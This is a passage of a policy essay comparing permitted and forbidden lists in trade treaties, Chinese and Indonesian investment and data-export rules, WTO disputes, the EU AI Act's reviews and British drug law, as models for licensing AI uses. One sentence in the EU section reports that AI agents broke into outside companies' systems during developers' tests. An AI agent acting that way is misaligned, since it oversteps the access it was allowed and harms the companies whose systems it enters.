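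They had three years from the agreement's entry into force to submit a draft forbidden list and have six to complete the change. Counting from January 2022, the drafts were due at the start of 2025 and the final lists are due at the start of 2028, so in December 2026 the members are in the review period. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, the poorest members, have up to 15 years. Australia and India's 2022 agreement has a similar arrangement, with a draft due after five years and a final list after six.

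New Zealand had often used forbidden lists before, so its choice of a permitted list shows that path dependence has limits. The switch should also help researchers compare the two kinds of list, because most of the eight countries will have written both for the same partners within a few years. This removes much of the selection problem, although the governments knew from the beginning that they would switch.

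A country can also switch to a forbidden list in name only. Indonesia accepted a forbidden list in its 2020 agreement with Australia, but in the annex for future restrictions it reserved a broad right to restrict services and then listed the commitments it would make. A legislature could do the same with AI by publishing a forbidden list whose last entry is "any other use that the regulator has not approved".

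### How far the comparison carries

A trade list binds governments in how they treat foreign suppliers, while a licence list binds companies and users. If a country leaves tutoring out of its GATS schedule, its government may still let foreign tutors work there, and the 2.3 estimate suggests that governments often do this. But if a permitted list for AI left out contract-signing agents, those agents would be illegal. So even if Adlung and Mamdouh are right that the choice of list matters little in trade, it could still matter a lot in AI licensing.

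A government also gives up less control by opening a sector to trade than by leaving a use of AI off a forbidden list. A foreign bank that benefits from national treatment must still obey the banking laws that apply to local banks. Even in a sector it has opened, a government can invoke the GATS's general exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and public order. A country that forgets to list a sector therefore loses some of its power to favour local companies, but it can still regulate both local and foreign ones. If a forbidden list for AI omits a dangerous use, ordinary law may be the only protection against it.

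In trade talks, each government also faces another that wants it to keep its list of exceptions short and will offer concessions in return. A legislature writing an AI law has no such counterpart. The extra openness of agreements with the United States may owe more to American bargaining power than to the use of such lists, so copying the lists might not reproduce it.

Trade lists also seldom deal with irreversible harm. If a country opens its tutoring market to foreign companies by mistake, local companies may lose customers, but the government can try to renegotiate or pay compensation. The damage has a rough upper limit, so a trade ministry can accept a few accidental openings in exchange for a simpler list. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't get them back. An AI regulator that listed only forbidden uses would have to know that the harm from the uses it left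 off was also limited.

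## What happened when countries changed their investment lists

When a government rewrites its own list, researchers can avoid part of the selection problem in the trade studies. China has rewritten its lists repeatedly since 2013, first for foreign investment and then for data exports. Indonesia overhauled its investment list in 2021.

### From approval to filing in Shanghai

Before 2013, foreigners who wanted to set up a company in China needed officials to approve its contract and articles of association, whatever the company planned to do. In September 2013, China opened a free trade zone in Shanghai and suspended this requirement there. The zone instead published a list of restrictions on foreign investors. Some listed fields were closed to foreign companies and the rest still required approval, while companies in any other field only had to file. The first list included even cotton,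 tea, Chinese herbs and salt, according to Sixth Tone's *Shrinking Negative List Marks Shanghai FTZ’s Decade of Progress* (2023). Even so, officials later reported that about nine in ten new foreign companies in the zone had set up by filing.

China extended the arrangement to the whole country in October 2016. Since 2020, foreign investors have not needed the separate filing and have only had to report information about themselves.

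The zone's list was revised seven times in its first decade, according to the Pudong government's *Shanghai FTZ pilots foreign investment attration* (2023). The early editions applied only in Shanghai, and the later ones applied in a growing number of free trade zones. A slightly longer list covers the rest of the country.

| Edition | Entries on the free trade zone list | Entries on the national list |
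|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 190 | – |
| 2014 | 139 | – |
| 2015 | 122 | – |
| 2017 | 95 | – |
| 2018 | 45 | 48 |
| 2019 | 37 | 40 |
| 2020 | 30 | 33 |
| 2021 | 27 | 31 |
| 2024 | – | 29 |

The national count was still 29 in June 2026, when a planning agency official said no restrictions remained in manufacturing, Xinhua reported.

### Fewer entries, but how much more freedom?

These counts overstate how much opened to foreigners. When the list fell from 190 entries to 139 in 2014, Shanghai officials said they had dropped 14 entries to open a field to foreigners and another 14 because the same restriction applied to Chinese investors. If the law bars everyone from running a casino, for example, foreigners still can't run one after casinos come off their list. The remaining 23 entries disappeared when officials rearranged the categories. So only about a quarter of the cut removed a barrier specific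 to foreigners, although officials also loosened 19 of the entries that stayed.

A list can also get shorter while closing more of the economy. For example, replacing separate entries for cotton, tea and salt with one for "farm and mineral products" would shorten the list by two entries but cover more products.

China's market-access list for all businesses has the same problem. Its 2025 edition cut the number of entries from 117 to 106, about 9%. But one entry can contain many separate measures, and LexisNexis reported that the nationwide measures fell only from 486 to 469, less than 4%. The shorter list also added approval requirements for civilian drones and non-commercial internet information services, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

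The rules for listed fields have also changed, which a count of the fields would not show. The 2019 edition of the national list, 发展改革委、商务部's *外商投资准入特别管理措施（负面清单）（2019年版）* (2019), required a special permit for foreign investment in any field that was listed but not banned. The 2024 edition, *外商投资准入特别管理措施（负面清单）（2024年版）* (2024), instead requires the authorities to refuse licences and registration to investors who don't meet the listed conditions. It also lets the State Council exempt particular investments from the list.

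### Growth, investment and bank risk

Economists have mostly studied the effects of the list by comparing places with and without a free trade zone. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in one group after a reform and subtracts the change in a group the reform did not cover. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

In *Does the Establishment of Shanghai Pilot Free Trade Zone Promote Yangtze River*, Liu and Hamir Basah studied 41 cities in and around the Yangtze delta between 2006 and 2022. They found that output per person rose by about 16% in 26 of the cities relative to the other 15. They attribute part of this increase to more bank lending and foreign investment.

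That is a very large effect for a zone that began with 29 square kilometres, and the study's design is a reason to doubt it. The 26 cities are the ones a 2016 government plan included in the delta's city cluster. In 2013 the list applied in only one of them, Shanghai, and only inside the zone. The study therefore compares cities in the plan with cities left out of it, and the planners may have chosen cities that were going to do well anyway. The result could include some spillover from Shanghai, but it is weak evidence of how a list affects the companies subject to it.

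The data on zones in other cities have a similar problem. Growth averaged 11.1% a year between 2010 and 2019 in 22 cities that had zones by 2017, compared with 9.8% in 262 cities without them, but these averages include several years before most of the zones existed.

In *Does the foreign negative list system aggravate domestic banking industry risks?*, Hminna, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined whether opening up to foreign investment made domestic banks riskier. They used data on 27 provinces from 2006 to 2016 and combined difference-in-differences with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other provinces that resembled Shanghai before the reform. If Shanghai then departs from the mix, the reform may be the cause. They found that credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay, fell in Shanghai's banks and kept falling relative to the comparison. The risk of running short of cash also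 fell, but that effect faded. They attribute these results to an inflow of foreign capital and less government interference.

This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a forbidden list to allow dangerous activities. But the study covers the reform in only one city and ends three years after it. China also kept its caps on foreign ownership of banks throughout that period, so the study doesn't show what happens when finance is fully open.

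Other results are mixed. Hminna and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tan and others, which found that the negative list brought significantly more capital into Shanghai's service industries. They also cite Su and colleagues, who compared 41 countries in 2017 and found that adopting negative lists made countries' service industries less competitive internationally.

None of the Shanghai studies can isolate the list's effect, because the zone introduced other changes at the same time. Customs procedures became simpler, companies could move money across the border more easily, and officials changed how they supervised businesses. It would be more informative to compare industries that left the list in a given year with industries that stayed on it, within the same zone. Even that comparison could be biased, because officials probably open the industries that are most ready for competition first.

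A short list doesn't guarantee investment. Foreign investment in China was 8.6% lower in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua, although the number of new foreign companies rose by 5.3%.

### Open on paper

Lawyers have been less impressed by the list than economists have. *Negative List in the SHPFTZ and Its Implications for China's Future FDI*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, calls it a step towards equal treatment but finds "low-level authority, uncertainty, limited effects, and incomplete reform".

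The complaint about authority makes sense because Shanghai's city government issued the first list, while ministries in Beijing ran many of the other licensing systems a foreign company would face. The city could waive its own approval but not a licence required by national law. A national statute now backs the list, which largely resolves the problem of authority, but China has not removed the other licences.

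The 2024 list explicitly keeps existing rules on approvals, qualifications and national security in force for fields it doesn't mention, such as parts of culture and finance. Foreign investors must also follow the market-access list. So a foreign bank may face no restriction on the investment list and still be unable to open until the financial regulator grants it a banking licence. Zhao argued in a 2020 study, cited by Hminna and colleagues, that local governments and particular industries might also go on restricting foreign companies as the list got shorter.

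Foreign companies can wait years for a licence after a country says it will open a sector to them. China announced in 2014 that it would let foreign companies process domestic card payments, but Mastercard's joint venture didn't receive its licence until November 2023.

Such licences may not be meant to keep foreign companies out, since local banks need them too. But a company can't tell from the list whether the next office will check its capital or leave its application unanswered. The Model AI Law, which borrows the negative-list method, would presumably leave other licensing requirements in place too, so a diagnostic tool that isn't on its list would still need approval as a medical device.

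### Indonesia's "positive list"

In February 2021 President Joko Widodo signed a regulation replacing Indonesia's negative list with what the government called a positive investment list. The name misleadingly suggests a move in the opposite direction from China. The negative list, issued in 2016, had closed 20 business fields to investors and restricted several hundred more. The new list named 245 priority fields that could receive tax breaks and other incentives, and kept conditions on 46 others.

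A field missing from the new list is open, usually to full foreign ownership. The list of priorities therefore shows only what the government wants to promote. The restrictions are still a forbidden list, but a much shorter one, because the law behind the regulation closed only six fields, including gambling and chemical weapons. If an AI law listed "priority uses" in this way, people could easily mistake them for the only permitted uses.

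Here too, some industries that were officially open remained restricted in practice. A foreign company generally had to invest more than 10 billion rupiah, then about $700,000, not counting land and buildings. That kept out a foreigner with a small design studio, even though design was open. Separate laws still limited foreign ownership in some industries, such as insurance.

The most controversial entry was alcohol production, which the old list had closed to new investment. The new regulation would have allowed such investment in four provinces with large non-Muslim populations, including Bali, but Islamic organisations objected. The president withdrew the provision on 2 March, two days before the regulation took effect, and an amended regulation in May put alcohol production among the closed fields.

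Opponents could find the change because the regulation had an entry for it. If officials had deleted alcohol from the closed fields without adding a new entry, production would have opened across the country, and the change might have been harder to spot.

Foreign investment in Indonesia grew by about 44% in 2022, but little of that growth should be credited to the list. A large share of the investment went into processing nickel, which Indonesia had encouraged by banning exports of the raw ore in 2020.

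### Data that may leave China

China has also tried both kinds of list, at almost the same time, to regulate data sent abroad. Companies that send important data or large amounts of personal information abroad must normally pass a security assessment, file a standard contract or obtain a certificate. In March 2024 the national internet regulator allowed free trade zones to write negative lists of the data that would still need these procedures. Tianjin published one in May and Beijing in August.

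Lingang, a newer part of Shanghai's zone, instead listed data it had cleared for export. Its lists came out shortly after Tianjin's, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Lingang New Area Releases Whitelists for Data Export*. They covered connected cars, mutual funds and biomedicine. According to China Daily, Lingang's rules let companies send general data abroad freely after applying to the zone's administration. Important data needed a security assessment, and nobody could export "core" data.

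Suppose a carmaker starts recording where drivers look, and neither Lingang's list nor Beijing's mentions this data. In Lingang, the company must follow the national procedures to export it. In Beijing, whose list covers the car industry, the company can export the data once officials have accepted a filing.

That freedom exists only in the industries a list covers. Shanghai's negative list, *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (2025), covers reinsurance, shipping, commerce and meteorology, and keeps the national rules for every other industry. It can therefore benefit a Shanghai hotel but not a toy factory.

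Adding entries to the list can therefore make companies freer. In November 2026, Zhejiang province added 11 entries on commodities, covering 38 data items, according to 刘 (2026) in *新增11条负面清单，覆盖7个具体场景，38个数据项 浙江自贸试验区大宗商品领域数据出境负面清单发布*. Commodity traders, who previously had no local list, can now see which data needs the national procedures, and the rest should be easier to export. Counting entries, as people do with the investment list, would make Zhejiang look stricter than before.

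### How quick and how popular the data lists are

Shanghai extended its negative list from the zone to the whole city in April 2026. Companies can export data that is not on the list "without the need for additional filings or declarations", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai expands application of negative list for outbound data transfers* (2026). But companies must file before they can use the list, and in practice this filing works much like a permit. Two city agencies review the filing and decide whether the data is on the list, and companies must then report on their exports every year, according to China Briefing.

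China's review of overseas data transfers seems to be quick. EMEA Tribune's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers* reports that the national process took under 30 working days in late 2024, down from 45. In Beijing, district officials have 10 working days to review a filing before the city makes its own check, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026). Shi (2025) reported that Shanghai's zone promised an answer within 15 working days when its list came out. Ford China's filing under Lingang's list of cleared data took a month, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Ford China completes cross-border data filing in Lin-gang Special Area* (2024).

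These times don't show that negative lists are faster. Ford is a single case from the list's first year, and Beijing's 10 days cover only the first stage. A company whose data turns out to be on a negative list must then go through a national procedure.

Beijing's list can at least simplify that procedure. Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* gives the example of a medical device company that wants to send data on 30,000 clinical trial participants abroad. National rules require a security assessment above 10,000 people, but Beijing has raised the limit for trials to 50,000, so the company can use a standard contract instead. The May 2026 edition of Beijing's list covers nine industries, including AI, and describes 612 data fields. A filing in Beijing lasts three years.

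Few companies seem to have used either kind of list so far. Lingang's service centre had completed filings for 32 companies in its first two years, after 330 requests for advice, according to Zou in *Shanghai's Two Cross-Border Data Service Centers See Demand Grow as Firms Hasten*. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai streamlines outbound data transfer filing for multinationals* (2026) announced the first filing under the citywide negative list in July, more than two months after the rules appeared. The filing came from the Asia-Pacific business of Zara's owner. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing expands negative list of outbound data transfer* (2026) lists Bayer, Samsung and Sanofi among the users but gives no total. Shanghai alone has nearly 80,000 foreign-funded companies, though many have no data that would need a filing.

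Lingang has since moved towards a negative list itself. People's Daily's *让数据跨境流动又快又好* (2026) describes how officials there began by working through individual cases. They worked with a foreign-owned logistics company that arrived in 2022 to establish which shipping data it could send abroad and how to protect it. After these small trials they tried a negative list, and they recently extended the company's clearance from one year to three. In June 2026 the national government backed more negative lists for data, in more industries, according to 新京报's *商务部等部门：15条举措推动利用外资固稳促优* (2026). Clearing cases one at a time may have taught Lingang's officials which data they needed to worry about, which they would have had to know to write a good list of restrictions.

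## Which list copes better with uses nobody foresaw

A forbidden list allows unforeseen uses of AI by default, so some harm can occur before officials ban the harmful ones. Under a permitted list, even harmless uses must wait for approval, which delays some benefits. Nobody knows in advance how large the harm or the delayed benefits will be.

### Late bans and late approvals

Let p be the share of new uses that turn out to be harmful. With a forbidden list, each of these costs society h a month until the government bans it after F months. With a permitted list, officials refuse the harmful uses, but each harmless use, worth b a month, has to wait A months for approval. The average new use then costs p·h·F with a forbidden list and (1 − p)·b·A with a permitted one. The permitted list costs less when

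p·h·F > (1 − p)·b·A

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 2% of new uses are harmful, a typical harmless use does 1 unit of good a month, a typical harmful use does h units of damage a month, approval takes 12 months and a ban takes 18. For each new use, the permitted list loses an average of 0.98 × 1 × 12 = 11.76 units of good while harmless uses wait for approval, and the forbidden list allows an average of 0.02 × h × 18 = 0.36h units of damage before harmful uses are banned. The permitted list does better if a typical harmful use does more than about 33 times as much damage in a month as a typical harmless one does good.

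| Change to the example | Permitted list is cheaper if h exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| 5% of new uses are harmful | 13 |
| Approval takes 3 months | 8 |
| A ban takes 3 months | 196 |
| Officials approve half of the harmful uses by mistake | 65 |

How quickly officials act matters as much as how dangerous the technology is. A government can use a permitted list even for moderately harmful technology if it approves uses quickly, and a forbidden list even for quite dangerous technology if it bans them quickly. If approvals and bans both take twice as long, the threshold stays at 33, but the losses under either list double.

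The last row is especially important for unforeseen uses, because an official who has never seen a use before may not recognise what is wrong with it. A harmful use approved by mistake does the same damage as one that needed no approval. The formula also leaves out officials' wages, the cost of applying and the harmless uses that people abandon because applying is too much trouble, all of which are further drawbacks of a permitted list.

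### Harm that a later ban can't undo

The formula holds only if harm stops when the ban arrives. But if a new use helps someone release a pathogen, a ban can't undo the deaths, whether it comes after 18 months or three. So the forbidden list needs an extra term, q·D, where q is the chance that a new use causes irreversible damage and D is the size of that damage. F doesn't appear in this term because a faster ban doesn't reduce it.

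Suppose ordinary harmful uses are fairly mild, with h at 10. The loss per new use is then 3.6 under the forbidden list and 11.76 under the permitted list, so the permitted list does better only if the extra term exceeds the difference of 8.16. If one new use in 10,000 causes irreversible damage, D must exceed 81,600. That is roughly the value of 980 harmless uses over seven years, and a serious epidemic could easily do that much damage. If the chance is one in a million, D must be a hundred times larger.

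Nobody has a reliable estimate of q, so we can't calculate how large this extra cost is. A permitted list also prevents irreversible harm only if officials recognise the danger when they review the application. If they miss it and approve the use, the 12-month wait only delays the harm.

### Many uses in one model

So far, officials have judged each use separately. With a general-purpose model, they may have to allow or stop all its uses together. Suppose one model has 1,000 new uses. Each month, 980 of them do one unit of good each, and the other 20 do h units of harm each. The model does more good than harm as long as h is below 49.

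If h is 40, a sensible regulator would let the model stay on the market under either list, because banning it would also end the 980 harmless uses. The permitted list then causes a year's delay and prevents none of the harmful uses in the long run. If h is 60, the regulator would refuse the model under a permitted list, but a forbidden list would let it do net damage for 18 months first. The threshold is therefore 49 instead of 33, regardless of how fast officials work.

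So between 33 and 49, a permitted list is better than a forbidden list if officials can license uses one at a time, and worse if they can't. Either kind of list makes more sense the more reliably developers can block particular uses of a model.

### Online betting on an American list

Officials or judges first have to decide whether a new use is really missing from a permitted list, because general words can cover things that the list's drafters never considered. Two World Trade Organization disputes depended on this question. Both concerned GATS schedules, in which countries name the services they open to foreigners.

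Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country with an online betting industry, complained in 2003 that American law kept its companies out. The United States had never knowingly promised to admit them. Its 1994 schedule of trade commitments didn't mention gambling, but it opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" and set no limits on supplying them from abroad. The two countries disagreed over whether that entry included betting.

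The United States argued that "sporting" covered gambling, so the exception excluded gambling. The original panel rejected this reading after consulting 13 dictionary definitions. In 2005, the WTO Appellate Body found the panel's approach too mechanical, since some dictionaries do connect "sporting" with betting, as in the old phrase "a sporting man". It found the entry ambiguous and turned to the documents negotiators had used to draft their schedules.

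One of these was a 1991 list of service sectors, keyed to a United Nations classification of products. The American entry closely followed the wording of this list, which matched "sporting and other recreational services" to group 964 in the UN classification. That group has one branch for sporting services and another for "other recreational services", which includes gambling and betting as number 96492.

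The United States pointed out that it had left the UN numbers out of its schedule. But its drafts had included a note that its entries matched the 1991 list unless otherwise stated. Several other countries, including Austria, Finland and Sweden, had explicitly excluded gambling from their commitments, and the United States could have done the same. The Appellate Body concluded that the United States had opened its market to betting.

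The Appellate Body also agreed with the panel that a complete ban on supplying a service amounts to a quota of zero, which the American commitment ruled out. Three federal laws therefore conflicted with the schedule. Antigua had also challenged state laws, but the Appellate Body dismissed that part of the case because Antigua had not explained how the eight laws in question worked.

The ruling did not open the American market. The United States could rely on an exception for protecting public morals, as long as it didn't favour American companies. The remaining problem was a law that seemed to let those companies take remote bets on horse races. WTO members adopted the ruling on 20 April 2005, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI (2005). A spokesman for the US trade office called the ruling effectively a win because the ban on internet gambling could continue, according to a press report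 reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign network. The United States later withdrew the commitment.

Irwin and Weiler (2008) agreed that a ban can count as a quota but accused the judges of "a textual fetish and a policy phobia", meaning that they relied on the wording and avoided asking what the rules were for. The case is only partly about an unforeseen use, because gambling had been classified as recreation years earlier and the American negotiators apparently didn't check. They could hardly have foreseen in early 1994 that people would bet through websites, but the commitment covered those because it set no limits on how a service could cross the border.

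### Sound recordings without discs

The second dispute dealt more directly with new technology. When China joined the WTO in 2001, its schedule opened "sound recording distribution services" to foreign companies in joint ventures with Chinese partners. Chinese rules later barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music over the internet. The United States requested consultations in April 2007, in a complaint that also covered films, books and magazines, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Trading Rights and Distribution Services for Certain Publications*.

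China said its promise covered only physical products such as CDs. On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body rejected this in *China* (2009) for several reasons. A "recording" can mean the recorded sound as well as the object that carries it. The neighbouring entry, on videos, included entertainment software, which people can also download. Another part of China's schedule already dealt with the distribution of physical goods, so China would have had little reason to list recordings separately if the entry covered only discs.

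China also argued that the words should keep the meaning they had in 2001, because the GATS lets countries open their markets step by step. The Appellate Body doubted that the 2001 meaning was any narrower, and added that the terms were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Otherwise, two countries with identical entries could have different obligations just because they had joined in different years. WTO members adopted the ruling in January 2010, and Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010) reported that China would have to change its rules.

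A court could read a permitted list for AI in the same way. In the five-use example, the law allows "drafting letters". Those words might well cover an agent that drafts a letter, sends it and then negotiates over the reply, although nobody had such an agent in mind. Courts could read the list even more broadly than the WTO did, because working without a licence is an offence, and many legal systems resolve doubts about an offence in favour of the accused.

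But a developer can't plan a business around a ruling that arrives years later. The dispute with China took nearly three years from the first request to the adopted ruling, and a start-up might run out of money in that time. Drafters who have learned from these cases may also write narrower entries. China could have written "distribution of sound recordings on physical media", which would have excluded online music and everything that came after it.

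### Clauses on new services

Trade negotiators have since tried to decide in advance what happens to services that don't exist yet. The agreement between the EU and Canada uses a forbidden list, so anything new should be open by default, but the two sides exempted new services that don't fit into the 1991 UN classification. If either side asks, they must negotiate about bringing such a service into the agreement, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*. A service doesn't count as new if the classification already had a place for it and only the technology for supplying it across borders was missing, so online betting wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

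The exemption may therefore cover very little. As the Appellate Body noted in the gambling case, the UN classification has a category for every good and service. It includes leftover categories, such as "other recreational services", for anything not classified elsewhere. A government that wanted to restrict a new service would have to show that the service didn't fit even these categories.

The 23 economies that began negotiating a separate services agreement in 2013 also disagreed about whether it should cover new services automatically. American negotiators wanted it to, while the EU wanted to stay free to treat foreign suppliers of those services differently. Each wanted the default that suited it, since the EU generally favours strict rules for new technology and the United States generally doesn't.

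The argument continues at the WTO. Many scholars think that GATS commitments apply whatever technology a company uses, and the gambling and music rulings support that view. But Kyvik Nordas reports that some members, particularly developing countries, regard digital services as new and therefore outside their schedules.

### Where AI fits in a services list

AI services are hard to classify even if trade law covers them, as IViR's *Artificial Intelligence and EU Trade Policy*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, presumes it does. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* says it is unresolved whether WTO rules treat generative AI as a good or a service. Countries' schedules still rely on the 1991 classification, and *Data-Driven Platform as Service* points out that services have changed significantly since then. The UN has updated its classification several times, but according to Kyvik Nordas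 this has only widened the gap between the UN's version and the list countries use for their schedules.

General-purpose models are also hard to classify. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body reasoned that a service can fall into only one sector of a country's schedule, because otherwise a country might promise full access for the same service in one place and none in another. Yet someone can use the same AI subscription to write software, get legal advice and learn French. Suppose a country has opened computer services completely and legal services hardly at all. If officials classify the subscription as a computer service, a foreign company can sell legal advice there without a lawyer. If they classify it by what the customer does with it, it belongs to several sectors at once, and the company can't know which rules apply until the customer asks a question.

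*AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that rules organised by sector are a poor fit for a general-purpose technology. In a thesis on AI policy and trade law, Soprana writes that how far the GATS limits a government's AI policy depends partly on how AI-powered services are classified.

A list would last longer if it defined each sector by the activity or function it covers, as Kyvik Nordas recommends. An entry for "advice on a person's legal rights" would cover a lawyer, a website and a chatbot, and would still make sense after the next invention. But an official who adds such an entry to a list of permitted uses may permit more than anyone intended.

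### What the EU's lists left out

Lists of restricted uses fail in the opposite way, because their wording may not cover a harmful use. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. A company that built one and named no high-risk purpose would have avoided nearly all the duties. A small firm that turned the model into recruitment software would have been responsible for a system it couldn't inspect.

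The member states' governments added rules for general-purpose systems to their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament added rules for foundation models in June 2023. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that began to apply in August 2025. The timing was partly luck, since legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared. A permitted list written in 2021 would have failed too, because ChatGPT would have been illegal until somebody changed the law.

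The European Commission must review the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. For the first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials sorted 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% involved AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The officials examined around 30% more closely to see whether either list covered them.

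They found some gaps and doubtful cases. AI systems that make fake nude pictures of real people, including children, didn't match the bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, because the systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. The EU has since banned them. Many incidents of political disinformation belonged to one of the eight high-risk areas but didn't clearly match any use listed there. The Commission left later guidelines to clarify whether the entry on influencing elections covers some of them. Most self-help chatbots that offer emotional support also matched no listed use, unless they qualified as medical devices or tried to read the user's emotions.

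The figures are rough because the OECD's monitor relies mostly on news reports from around the world, and the short summaries often left the officials unsure how to classify an incident. Journalists also report the harms they can see, so a database like this provides little evidence about harms that nobody has noticed. Still, the review shows that other laws often cover uses missing from the AI Act's lists, which makes a forbidden list less risky than it would be on its own.

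But officials can rely on other laws too readily. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought existing cybersecurity law covered most of the danger, and in May 2026 it only marked the idea for further monitoring. In the following months, several leading developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. No list of deployed uses described such incidents.

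The proposed ban probably wouldn't have covered these agents either, since their developers hadn't intended them to spread malware. A list of permitted uses would have helped only if it had also covered laboratory testing. The break-ins therefore support regulating developers and capabilities more than they support either list.

### When Britain changed its default for drugs

British drug law is one of the few cases in which a government switched from one default rule to the other and then measured what happened. The Misuse of Drugs Act of 1971 lists controlled substances, and chemists learned to alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result as a "legal high". When ministers banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, shops began selling a related drug, naphyrone, which ministers banned that July. In 2014 the EU's drugs agency recorded 101 substances it had never seen before.

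The Psychoactive Substances Act reversed the default in May 2016. It made it a crime to produce, import or supply any substance that affects mental functioning by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, if people are likely to take it for that effect. It exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and left drugs on the 1971 list to the older law. Apart from the drugs on that list, Britain now had a permitted list for psychoactive substances. People could still legally possess the new substances outside prison.

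The Home Office, the ministry responsible, evaluated the law in 2018. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the substances. The share of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had taken one in the past year fell from 0.7% in the year before the ban to 0.4% in the year after it. Among those aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabis remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

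The law did not cause the whole fall. Use in the wider age group had dropped from 0.9% to 0.7% the year before, and Britain added a large group of synthetic cannabis products to the 1971 list a few months after the new law began.

Later death counts are less encouraging. The Office for National Statistics counted 123 deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales in 2016 and 61 in 2017, but 125 in 2018 and 258 in 2021. Much of the later rise came from illicit sedatives related to Valium. Some of these were already on the 1971 list by then, so the deaths reflect the limits of drug laws as a whole as much as those of a general ban. The switch ended open sale in shops, which a list of banned molecules had failed to do, but did much less to stop people willing to break the law. A permitted list for AI would probably also control companies that sell openly better than people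 who run downloaded models at home.

The general ban also needed interpreting. Before it took effect, the government's scientific advisers concluded that "poppers", which people inhale for a brief rush, fell outside its definition because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018 the Court of Appeal ruled in a case about nitrous oxide (laughing gas) that indirect effects count, which put the legality of poppers in doubt. In 2023 the government also added nitrous oxide to the 1971 list, largely to punish possession. Britain now has a general ban with exemptions and a growing list of named drugs.

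A general ban on AI would be harder to define. Scientists can more or less test in a laboratory whether a substance is psychoactive, but they have no comparable test for whether a new use of AI is dangerous. A ban on AI that "affects a person's mental functioning" would cover every chatbot.

### Temporary and class-wide bans

Drug law also offers a way to improve a forbidden list without changing the default rule. Since 2011, British ministers have been able to ban a new drug for up to a year while scientific advisers study it. They first did this in April 2012 with methoxetamine, a ketamine substitute, and made the ban permanent the following year. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would work similarly for AI models, though they would last for months rather than up to a year.

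In the formula, a temporary ban reduces F. If officials can suspend a harmful use after three months instead of 18, a permitted list is worth having only when h exceeds 196. But officials acting on thin evidence will sometimes suspend a harmless use, which then has to wait just as it would under a permitted list. A permitted list can also include a temporary measure. If officials let applicants start provisionally after three months and still stop the harmful uses before they begin, the threshold for h falls to 8. Neither measure does much to prevent irreversible harm in the first few weeks.

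The other method is to ban a whole class of chemicals. In 2018 the United States temporarily banned all substances with a structure related to fentanyl, a very strong painkiller, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. Chemists can no longer make a legal product by adding an atom to the molecule. Critics objected that the class includes untested molecules, some of which may be harmless or medically useful. Suppliers can also switch to drugs outside the class. Nitazenes, strong opioids with a different structure, have since spread in several countries, and Britain banned a broad class of them in January 2025.

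A legislature could write entries that cover a whole class of AI uses by describing an effect instead of a product. For example, a ban on making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent would cover an app that undresses people in photographs, a general-purpose model that does the same thing on request, and whatever replaces them. A ban on only the apps would miss the model. The legislature would still need a new entry for fake recordings that ruin someone's reputation in other ways.

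## When a permission cannot be taken back

A quick ban limits the harm from a use that officials should never have allowed, but the government has to be free to impose it. Trade treaties sometimes take away that freedom on purpose, so that companies can rely on a market staying open. AI laws can also limit that freedom, and some AI systems are hard to withdraw even when the law allows it.

### Ratchet, standstill and reservation

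NAFTA let each country keep the restrictions it listed in the agreement's first annex. Under Article 1108, a country could also amend a listed restriction, as long as the change did not make the restriction conform less with the agreement than it had "immediately before the amendment". The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which 11 countries signed in 2018, repeats this wording in Article 9.12, as Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* shows.

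The word "immediately" creates a ratchet. Suppose a country caps foreign ownership of tutoring companies at 49% when the agreement takes effect, and later raises the cap to 60%. Lowering it to 55% would then breach the treaty, because the new cap must be compared with 60%, even though 55% is more open than the 49% the country originally listed.

Under a standstill, any change is compared with the starting level of 49%, so the country may go back to 55% or even 49%. It has even more freedom if it listed tutoring in its second annex. The *North American Free Trade Agreement* allows "new or more restrictive" measures in the sectors listed there.

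| Change to the ownership cap | Standstill at 49% | Ratchet | Second-annex reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 49% to 60% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| From 60% to 55% | Allowed | Breach | Allowed |
| From 60% to 40% | Breach | Breach | Allowed |

Even under the CPTPP's second annex, a government that tightens a rule can't use foreign investors' nationality as a reason to force them to sell what they already own.

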